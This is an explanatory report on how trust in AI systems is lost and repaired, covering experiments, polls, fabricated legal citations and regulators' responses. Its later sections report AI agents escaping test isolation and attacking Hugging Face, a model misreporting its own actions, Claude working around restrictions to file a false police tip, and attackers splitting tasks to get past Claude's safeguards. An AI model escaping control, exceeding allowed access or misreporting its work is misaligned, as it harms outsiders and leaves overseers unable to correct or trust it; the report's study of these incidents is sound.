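Average trust fell from about 8 out of 10 to between 4 and 5 in both groups. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 7.9 among players who got the explanation and 6.2 among those who did not. The explanation seems to have helped people interpret what the robot did next, although it did not prevent the initial drop. On a longer questionnaire that players completed before and after the game, however, scores fell by almost the same amount in both groups, 5.8 points out of 100 with the explanation and 6.4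 without it.

Han and Ko also conclude that explanations help, but the explanation in their experiment does not seem to have given people much more trust by the end. Final trust averaged 4.75 with an explanation and 4.73 without one. Both groups had started at similar levels too, so the effect Han and Ko report probably comes from a difference in the second round. Either the group that received the explanation had lost more trust beforehand, or the explanation made the loss smaller.

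### Repeated failures

A second failure after an apology or a promise is evidence about the repair as well as the system. Suppose the vendor announces that it has fixed a fault, and the employee thinks there is an 80% chance that the fix worked. The agent fails on 20% of requests if the fault remains and on 1% if it is gone. If the agent fails on the next request, the chance that the fix did not work rises from 20% to 83%, and the employee should also give less weight to the vendor's next announcement.

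Trust seems to become harder to restore after repeated failures. Esterwood and Robert tested all four kinds of message with a robot that kept failing, and according to Webb and colleagues, none fully restored trust. It is hard to tell whether the messages had stopped working or the robot failed again before trust could recover.

In the construction experiment, by contrast, participants seem to have reacted too little to failures. After both tasks, average trust was 61.0, only 4.3 points below where it began. By the benchmark, two successes and two failures should raise the chance that a system is unsound from 5% to 93%. The evidence is limited, however, because Naderi and colleagues varied the order of the tasks, so their averages do not separate first failures from second ones. A participant could also reasonably think that a robot's ability to carry bricks has little to do with its ability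 to count them.

### Calibrated trust or just the feeling

An attempt to repair trust restores calibrated trust only if it brings a person's expectations closer to how the system will perform. Suppose an apology raises the employee's estimate of the agent's accuracy from 80% to 90%. If the vendor has fixed the fault and the agent is now right 90% of the time, her new estimate is correct. If the agent is still right only 80% of the time, she will expect 100 errors in every 1,000 requests when it actually makes 200.

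Researchers could test this by giving people the same message from two systems, one that the maker has fixed and one that it hasn't. If trust recovers equally in both cases, even after people have had a chance to see each system work, the message has restored the feeling of trust without helping people judge whether the system is reliable. None of the three repair experiments made this comparison.

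The firefighting robot's explanation was true, so it probably moved people's trust in the right direction. But the players could not verify it during the game, and a robot that falsely reported an evacuation might have regained just as much trust. If blaming outside factors restores the most trust, makers have an incentive to do so whether or not the explanation is true. The airline should compare the vendor's explanation with its own records before passing it on to staff.

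A good explanation of an error might improve users' decisions without raising their average trust. Suppose an AI agent is right on 95% of simple flight bookings and 70% of bookings with a partner airline, and an employee who uses it expects 90% accuracy on both. If she learns that an error came from misreading the partner's fares, she should trust the agent more on simple bookings and less on the partner's.

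Without such an explanation, distrust tends to spread from one subject to another. In another version of the betting game, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed mathematics and trivia questions but made the system confidently wrong on only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. Some spread was reasonable because one system answered both, but someone who knew the fault was confined to mathematics would have had no reason to bet less on trivia.

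### Short experiments with invented stakes

All of the experiments on errors and repair were short, and nobody stood to lose very much.

| Experiment | People | Length | What an error cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Ko, three rounds of advice | 294 | 15–20 minutes | An imaginary investment loss |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | About 300 | 7 minutes | Up to 10 cents a round |
| Freel and colleagues | 364 | 14 minutes | An imaginary false alarm |
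| Kim and colleagues | 157 | 17 minutes | A course choice that needed correcting |
| Webb and colleagues | 38 | 20 minutes | A delay in a game |
| Naderi and colleagues | 30 | 90–120 minutes | A failed task with foam bricks |

Someone who loses an imaginary fund has very little at stake, so the ratings may reflect confidence more than trust. Real losses could make people react more strongly, but they could also make people think harder about whether one error is representative, so the effects would not necessarily be larger.

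The experiments also made errors unusually easy to see. Participants usually learned about a failure at once and often saw the correct answer too. In ordinary use, automation bias can keep people from noticing an error, and a passenger may never find out that the agent wrongly refused a claim. People who seem to trust a system too much after an error may not have noticed the error.

A session of a few minutes also can't show how trust changes over months. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken trust or mistrust. A user could forget 50 uneventful successes and remember one expensive failure, or hear about other people's failures in the meantime. Most participants knew the system only from the few rounds they had just seen, while an employee may have worked with the refund agent for a year.

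The airline could learn more by checking its own records for how often the employee overrules the agent's correct decisions in the weeks before and after she sees a serious error. If she starts rejecting many more correct decisions, and the agent's accuracy hasn't changed, she is probably over-reacting. If she keeps approving errors of the kind she has just seen, she is under-reacting, however much or little she says she trusts the agent.

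## Why people keep using systems they do not trust

People can use AI more without trusting it more. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% of US adults in March 2026 had used AI to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025. Only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, nearly the same share as a year earlier. Even if everyone in that 21% used AI for research, another 30% of adults, or about 59% of those who used it for research, did so without that much trust.

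Trust in a tool depends on how often a person expects it to be right, while use also depends on how much work it saves. Suppose the refund agent starts drafting letters to passengers. An employee needs 12 minutes to write a letter herself, 3 minutes to check a draft against the booking, and another 10 minutes to correct a wrong one. If one draft in ten is wrong, each letter takes her 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4 minutes on average. If three in ten are wrong, each takes 6 minutes, still half the time she needs without the agent. Her trust could therefore fall a long way while the agent still saved her time.

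This assumes that she checks every draft. If she sends them unread, she saves the full 12 minutes, but some passengers get wrong letters. She might give the same answers in both cases to a survey that covered only whether she used the agent and whether she trusted it. Heavy use of a distrusted system is mainly a problem when people also don't check its output, which most polls don't measure.

### What polls can and cannot show

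Quinnipiac's trust question covered AI-generated information in general. 49% of respondents said they trusted it "only some of the time", and another 27% said "hardly ever". Someone who trusts a chatbot on recipes but not on tax law could reasonably give the first answer and keep asking it about recipes. Distrust was common even among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. 25% of them trusted its information most or almost all of the time, compared with 12% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

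People may also use a system they distrust because they expect somebody to check it. In the poll, 81% wanted both a human and an AI tool to read their medical scans, even if the tool was proven to be more accurate than a human.

These figures can't show how any particular failure affected trust. The Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,397 adults, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. If the 2025 sample was about as large, trust could have fallen by three points without the polls reliably detecting it. Opposite changes could also cancel out in the average, for example if long-standing users lost trust while more trusting people started using AI. To attribute a change to one failure, a pollster would have to interview the same people shortly before and after it, and compare those who had heard about it with those who hadn't.

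A later survey, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, has a similar limitation. It reports on 5,154 US adults who answered online in July 2026. Katherine Ognyanova's team concluded that using AI seems to increase people's confidence much faster than their knowledge. But people who were already confident may use AI more, and the sample was not random.

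### Invented citations in court

Court filings provide better evidence about particular failures because judges describe them in public and often punish them. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case against an airline. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of such decisions, their filing cited at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the other side and the judge questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

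The fine became famous, but lawyers and people representing themselves kept filing invented citations. The following series combines snapshots of Charlotin's database from MPR News (2025), Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* and the legal data company Vaquill (2026) with the database's own total for May.

| Date | Cases worldwide | Average added per day since the previous date |
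|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 206 | – |
| December 2025 | 712 | About 3 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | About 5 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5 |

The total of 2,184 includes warnings as well as fines, and more people representing themselves than lawyers, so it isn't the number of lawyers that courts have punished. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counted 668 US cases from 2026 as of 27 July. People representing themselves were responsible for 405, lawyers for 256 and judges for four.

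### Acceleration, plateau or decline

Reports based on this database reach different conclusions. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes the problem as accelerating, because the first half of 2026 produced 574 US cases, compared with 526 in all of 2025. Charlotin, however, told Scientific American in spring 2026 that the number had levelled off at around 350 to 400 decisions a quarter worldwide.

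Both can be right, because most of the 2025 cases came late in the year. Suppose the four quarters of 2025 had 20, 60, 160 and 286 US cases, and the first two quarters of 2026 had 287 each. The first half of 2026 would then have more cases than all of 2025, 574 to 526, even though the quarterly number had barely changed since the autumn. The real quarterly figures will differ, but Bloomberg Government reported that Charlotin was adding two or three cases a day in September 2025 and five or six by December.

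In October, Keckley (2026) reported in Law360 that the worldwide number had fallen in both the second and third quarters, according to a legal scholar's new research. The fall could be real, but delays in finding decisions can also produce one. Suppose courts issue 400 relevant decisions every quarter, and Charlotin finds 60% of them in the same quarter, 25% in the next and 15% in the one after that. In early October, his list would show 400 decisions for the first quarter, 340 for the second and 240 for the third. Comparing how many decisions he had found by, say, one month after each quarter ended would remove most of this effect.

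The US list has kept growing at about the same rate. It rose from 1,058 cases at the start of June, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), to 1,240 on 27 July and 1,492 on 10 October, a little over three cases a day in both periods. Some of the added decisions were probably months old, so these totals can't rule out a recent fall in new decisions. Very long delays in listing decisions seem rare, though, since the US count for 2025 had stopped growing by the middle of 2026. The evidence for a steady rate is stronger than for a decline.

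### Why a count of decisions is not an error rate

An invented citation has to get through several stages before it appears in the database:

cases recorded = AI-assisted filings × share with invented material × share that someone notices × share that a court discusses × share that Charlotin finds

The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that the last three shares are probably too low. People miss many invented citations, judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, which rarely publish them where Charlotin could look.

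The number of AI-assisted filings has also grown. Researchers at Stanford compared court documents with filings that contained known AI errors and with others written before ChatGPT. They found signs of AI drafting in almost none of the 2022 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California, but in more than a third of those from 2026 (Stanford HAI, *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*). The exact share is uncertain because one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) found that the share of federal civil cases in which someone had no lawyer rose from a long-term average of 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year.

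More filings can raise the number of cases added to the database each year even while AI makes mistakes less often. Suppose lawyers and litigants submit 10,000 AI-assisted filings in one year, and 10% contain an invented citation. If a fifth of those end up in the database, it gains 200 cases. The next year, they submit 40,000 filings and only 4% contain an invented citation. If a fifth of those are again included, the database gains 320 cases, which is 60% more than the year before even though the error rate fell by 60%.

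In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of the free ChatGPT model and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% in the early versions to 1.23% in mid-2024. But the number of US cases in the database rose from 11 in 2023 to 37 in 2024 and 524 in 2025.

### Why the growth stopped

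Better tools may explain the plateau, but the direct evidence is weak. In the same test, the share of invented citations rose again to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which are harder to check. The test did not include later models, which may do better, or tools made for lawyers. A well-known study found errors in 17% to 33% of those legal tools' answers, but LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls the study outdated and notes that it left out newer models that were available when it was published.

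Greater awareness and fear of punishment should affect lawyers most, since they can lose their licences and have read about *Mata* for three years. If either were the main cause, lawyers' share of the cases should have fallen. By Langham's count, it was 40% in 2025 and 38% in the first seven months of 2026. The number of 2026 cases involving US lawyers then grew from 256 in late July to 361 in Vaquill's October count, or about 1.4 new cases a day, compared with 1.2 a day earlier in the year. The two counts may define lawyers slightly differently.

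Some sanctions have become severe. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a court ordering a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 towards the other side's legal fees. But by Langham's figures, the share of cases with monetary sanctions fell from 19% in 2025 to 9% in 2026, although she argues that judges have lost patience. Some of the newer cases may still lead to fines.

A small chance of a modest fine may not be enough to make a lawyer check. Suppose a brief has ten citations, each with GPT-5.1's 6.57% chance of being invented. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9343¹⁰ ≈ 49%. Among US lawyer cases with a recorded payment, Vaquill found a median of $3,000. If courts notice and fine one faulty brief in ten, then:

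expected fine = 0.49 × 0.1 × $3,000 ≈ $150

Many lawyers could earn more than that in the time it takes to check ten citations. At $55,000, the expected fine would be about $2,700. This calculation understates the deterrent, because a suspension or a ruined reputation could cost much more than either amount, but it shows that the chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the fine.

The count could also have levelled off because judges stopped writing about invented citations once they were no longer news, or because more lawyers and clerks caught them before filing. Only the second would reduce the number of errors in filings, but both would look the same in the database.

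### What warnings achieve

Warning people about an AI system's errors can increase checking on one task and have no visible effect on another. Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for both. Scientific American reports that students who had read the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to check them, but that the mathematics warning had no significant effect and few students checked the answers to those problems.

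The students explained that they already trusted AI with mathematics and were short of time. Chi Vu, one of the researchers, concluded that "awareness alone isn't enough". The results also suggest that a warning works best when it fits what people already suspect, though two tasks are too few to establish this.

A general warning to distrust an AI system also doesn't help people tell good answers from bad ones. If a stern memo led the employee to reject more of the refund agent's decisions at random, most of the extra ones she rejected would be correct. A warning that the agent often misreads partner airlines' fares would help her choose which decisions to check.

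Even a specific, personal warning can fail to make people more careful with AI. In Louisiana, a law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI. In Alabama, another lawyer promised the state's supreme court not to cite invented cases again and then did so in the next sentence. Cases like these reach the news because the warning failed, so they don't show how many lawyers became more careful after being warned.

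### Why people do not check

In *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, Matthew Lee draws on hundreds of cases from outside the UK and concludes that no single explanation fits them all. Each of the main explanations implies a different remedy.

| Why people rely on AI without checking | What should help if this is the main reason |
|---|---|
| They are short of time. | Longer deadlines or less work |
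| Checking costs too much. | Free, quick access to the sources |
| They have no alternative. | Affordable help from a person |
| They never discover the errors. | Prompt feedback |
| They reasonably accept some errors. | Making them bear more of the loss |

Lawyers often tell judges that they lacked time, but a lawyer facing a fine has a reason to offer a sympathetic excuse. The Boston students also mentioned time limits, and the explanation is more believable from them because they had no fine to avoid. But the time limit in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment did not clearly make people worse at spotting bad advice. Time pressure may therefore explain why people skip a check better than it explains why they believe a wrong answer.

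Some citation errors are harder to check than others. Anyone can look for a case on CourtListener, a free database, so difficulty is a poor excuse for many of the wholly invented cases. It better explains errors where the case exists but does not support the argument, because someone has to find the opinion and read it. According to Legal Reader, 53% of 3,609 errors in one analysis were invented cases and 26% misrepresented real ones. The lawyers in *Mata* blamed their limited subscription to a legal database, and people without lawyers usually have no subscription.

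AI can do some of the checking, but it also creates work. When Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in legal briefs, a checking agent built on GPT-5 found 84.4% of them, taking an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. Its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was 55.0%, which implies that only about 40% of its warnings were correct, so a person would still have to look into every one.

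A lack of alternatives would explain why people who represent themselves keep using these systems, since many of them can't afford a lawyer. They account for about 60% of US cases. The explanation may also apply to lawyers with few resources. Stanford CIS found that 90% of the law firms in cases up to October 2025 were solo practices or small firms, though that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all court filings such firms produce. A lack of alternatives also seems unlikely to explain the judges on Langham's list.

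People may stop checking because they have not discovered any errors. If 6.57% of citations are invented, a lawyer who looks up two of them will find nothing wrong 87% of the time and may conclude that the rest are fine. Sophie Nightingale, who studies how people use AI guidance, told Scientific American that users never get "to the ground truth" and so have no reason to question the tool. Shaw and Nave's experiment with feedback only partly supports this explanation, because they also paid people for correct answers. Nor does it fit the Louisiana lawyer, who knew about the errors in his first draft and still did not read the second.

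Reasonable acceptance probably explains much of the use reported in the Quinnipiac poll. Someone who asks a chatbot about the history of their town loses little if one date is wrong, and can look up anything important. Reasonable acceptance is a much weaker defence of an unchecked court filing, because the lawyer saves an hour while the client may lose an argument and the other side pays its lawyers to search for cases that don't exist.

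## What companies, courts and regulators re-examine after a failure

Organisations revise their trust in AI systems more visibly than individuals do, because they write that trust into permits, contracts and procedures that somebody has to change. A lawyer who stops trusting a chatbot, by contrast, can keep using it without asking anyone. An organisation's revision usually takes four steps: detecting the failure, disclosing it to outsiders, investigating the cause, and changing a permission or practice.

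The steps can come in a different order, and some may never happen. Suppose the airline's analyst notices the outdated $100 fee and corrects the fare table the same afternoon. The practice has changed, but no passenger knows she is owed money, and nobody has asked why the table was wrong.

### Who disclosed the Hugging Face attack

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face became the first to disclose the attack by OpenAI's escaped test agents, but it did not name the attacker. By the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

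OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI says this match was one of the clues that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Without Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI would still have known that its agents had misbehaved, but it might have taken longer to learn whom they had harmed.

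| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible. |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training and wider monitoring. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports. |
| 20 September | Another OpenAI model escaped isolation, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. |
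| 16 November | California sued OpenAI, which named four outside assessors the same day. |
| 18 November | OpenAI published new rules for training and release. |

### How independent the investigation was

The evaluator METR and Redwood Research agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July. They planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all. METR says both extra visits substantially deepened its understanding and led it to revise the report.

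The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions about the agents' behaviour, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, and they published a statement that they had noted every redaction important to their conclusions. One of these notes concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model.

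The Decoder lists what METR had said a full investigation would need. It got much less.

| What a full investigation needs | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that powered about 95% of the agents. |
| Complete records | They had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. |
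| Interviews with staff | They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. |
| A search of the training data for causes | This was out of scope. |
| A judgement on the planned remedies | This was out of scope. |
| Weeks or months | They had six days on site. |

Critics argue that an investigation isn't independent if the company under investigation sets the questions, chooses the data and can remove text. They add that investigators who hope to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. In the investigators' defence, they took no payment, read unredacted records and published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. METR had said that narrower investigations could give the public basic facts sooner.

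Both sides have a point, since the findings are strong on the agents' behaviour but don't cover OpenAI's response. The limited scope probably mattered more than the redactions, because investigators can tell readers that a passage is missing but can't estimate what they would have found by asking questions they weren't allowed to ask.

The dispute grew when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October. Two of them had helped investigate the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). One of the three, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied punishing them for speaking out. Whichever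 account is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an investigator.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. It names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that will examine parts of the company's safety work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links the move to political pressure and to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which OpenAI had agreed to independent assessments.

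Apollo's terms deal with redaction more carefully. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but objects that they fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outsiders the same access as employees. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, so they won't review decisions like the one that mattered in June, when staff traced an alert to the agents and let the test continue.

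### What OpenAI changed

Before the attack, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest. It acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. It now requires such monitoring for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and for evaluations of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers.

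OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It was responding partly to the attack, but it also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the highest risk level in its safety framework. It might therefore have slowed down even if no agent had escaped.

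The improvements did not prevent another escape, and *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes them as insufficient. On 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured DNS service, which translates website names into network addresses. *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the model used this access to query a public chatbot. This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

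On 28 September OpenAI also held back the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems told Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar". PYMNTS adds that it did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it followed people's intentions, and was more often dishonest about its own actions. Holding back the release is a more direct sign of changed standards than a pause, because the company gave up a product it had nearly finished.

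OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, drops the assumption that an isolated environment is enough to contain a capable model. The most advanced models now train without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and OpenAI says a central "Control Room" can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

The speed of the switch matters only after somebody decides to use it. California alleges that OpenAI detected the September escape within minutes but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If the refund agent were paying false claims at $600 a minute, a two-hour wait for a decision would cost the airline $72,000, and a further 35 seconds to carry it out would cost $350. OpenAI's August procedure gave staff 30 minutes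 to rule out a false alarm on the most serious alerts before they were expected to pause the activity. An automatic stop would be faster, but each false alarm would interrupt legitimate work.

OpenAI also wants safety cases for training, not only for release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. This moves towards what Feakins and colleagues asked for in March. But in September OpenAI still described full safety cases as an aspiration, and requiring developers to write a safety case is of little use unless an inadequate one can stop the run.

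### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th, and sued on 16 November. The state makes two claims that don't require an AI-specific law. It argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

In one part of the case, Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The alerts in June and July support this, and OpenAI has conceded that, "with hindsight", some early signals could have led to a faster response. But that qualification is fair, and the state would have a stronger case if it showed what staff could learn from those alerts at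 the time and what else needed their attention.

The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had made only 27 public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). IBTimes UK cautions that these were not 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. If the figures are right, anyone who judged OpenAI's record from public reports would have seen about a third of the known incidents.

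OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). That may be true of models misbehaving, but it's a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI misled people, which depends on what OpenAI said and knew.

California seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation by both defendants, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. If it counted 100,000 misled customers, the total would be $500 million. The orders California wants may matter more than either sum. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices. So far the lawsuit has not changed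 OpenAI's practices or made it give up profits, and OpenAI made its changes before a court required any.

### Anthropic's false police tip

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

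In one July test, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm, but this also meant that the police did not recognise it as an AI failure. Only Anthropic could connect the tip to a test, and it took about two months to detect and report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The remedy for a delay like this depends on how much of it was spent on detection and how much on deciding what to say, since better monitoring shortens only the time spent on detection.

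Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. In effect, it stopped assuming that a model would keep a test from affecting outsiders. OpenAI later adopted the same remedy for training, with the same drawback. An agent that customers use on the live web will encounter changing pages, login screens and hostile text that a closed copy of the web may not contain. Making a test environment safer can therefore make it harder to justify the assumption that test conditions match use. For example, an airline that disconnected its test agent from email would avoid sending refusals to real passengers but would learn less about how the agent handles their replies.

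### When a regulator can suspend a permit

California's attorney general can't force OpenAI to change anything without persuading a judge. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could act faster against Cruise in 2023, because Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, needed DMV permits to run driverless taxis.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, because its software had misjudged the type of collision. Cruise met the California DMV the next day. The DMV says that Cruise showed it video only up to the first stop, that it learned about the dragging from another agency, and that it received the full video on 13 October. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

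Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. It hired a law firm, which later concluded that employees had tried to show it but a poor internet connection had interfered, and that they had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

The DMV gave both danger and misrepresentation as grounds, so we can't tell from its order whether either would have been enough alone. Two earlier cases help a little. In August 2023, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV only asked the company to halve its fleet. Disclosure was not in dispute then, but the crash was also less disturbing, so either difference could explain the milder response. In 2018, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, without accusing Uber of hiding video. A serious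 enough crash can therefore lead officials to suspend a company's permission even when they don't allege misrepresentation.

The dragging would probably have led to some restriction whatever Cruise had said, and the incomplete disclosure probably made it a full suspension. When a regulator that depends on a company for crash reports finds that one left out important facts, it has to reconsider the company's other reports too. The two assumptions also needed different fixes. Cruise updated the software in 950 cars within weeks, but new software could not show that its next report would be complete. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

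Regulators have since both relaxed and increased their scrutiny of automated cars. In June 2025 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, gave companies longer to report serious crashes involving these cars and stopped requiring reports of some minor ones. In October it began investigating Waymo, a taxi company owned by Alphabet, after one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus. Waymo updated its software, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported more violations afterward. Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars in December. A second federal agency opened an investigation in January 2026, but none of these steps took Waymo's taxis off the road.

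A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Before that, officers could stop such a car but had no driver to ticket. If the DMV compares these notices, it could find a pattern of small violations before a serious crash.

### Incident reporting under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, so that regulators don't have to wait for a victim or a journalist to expose a failure. Serious incidents include death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of fundamental rights. Providers normally have up to 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 for the most widespread incidents or a disruption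 of critical infrastructure.

The article's reporting duty had a start date of 2 August 2026 and covers only high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for those systems until December 2027 or later. If those rules are delayed, the reporting duty can be in force while clearly covering few systems.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the Commission's draft guidelines on applying the article wrongly assume that one system causes one incident at one time. They cite pricing programs at German petrol stations, which reacted to one another until prices rose, although nobody had told them to coordinate. They also cite a cyberattack in which the attackers divided the work into harmless-looking tasks for Claude. No single price or task would look like a serious incident.

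The objection applies to simpler failures too. If the refund agent used its outdated fare table for 20,000 passengers, it would withhold $2 million in total, but no passenger would lose more than $100. The company would never have to report this under a rule that applied to each decision separately. But a rule that covered any group of related errors would need a threshold, or companies would have to report every common bug. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the definition to include cumulative harm, and they want users, researchers and whistleblowers to be able to report incidents themselves. Allowing outside reports might help more at first, because an outsider can notice a pattern that no single provider sees.

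The attack on Hugging Face fits that description, since hundreds of agents took part over several days. But Article 73 would probably not have covered it even with better guidelines, because the Act generally excludes testing before a system goes on the market, and the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release.

A separate part of the Act covers the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It may apply to a report from OpenAI about agents that had taken over a German website, which a Commission spokesman confirmed in September had been sent. Interfax-Ukraine attributes the Commission's powers to the Digital Services Act, but the spokesman said the Commission gained them in early August, which matches the AI Act's timetable for general-purpose models.

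### The Air Canada chatbot

Courts usually re-examine a smaller assumption than regulators do, about who should bear one particular loss. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, he asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the website said the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused his claim, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would update it.

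Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and he took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it ruled that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was more reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

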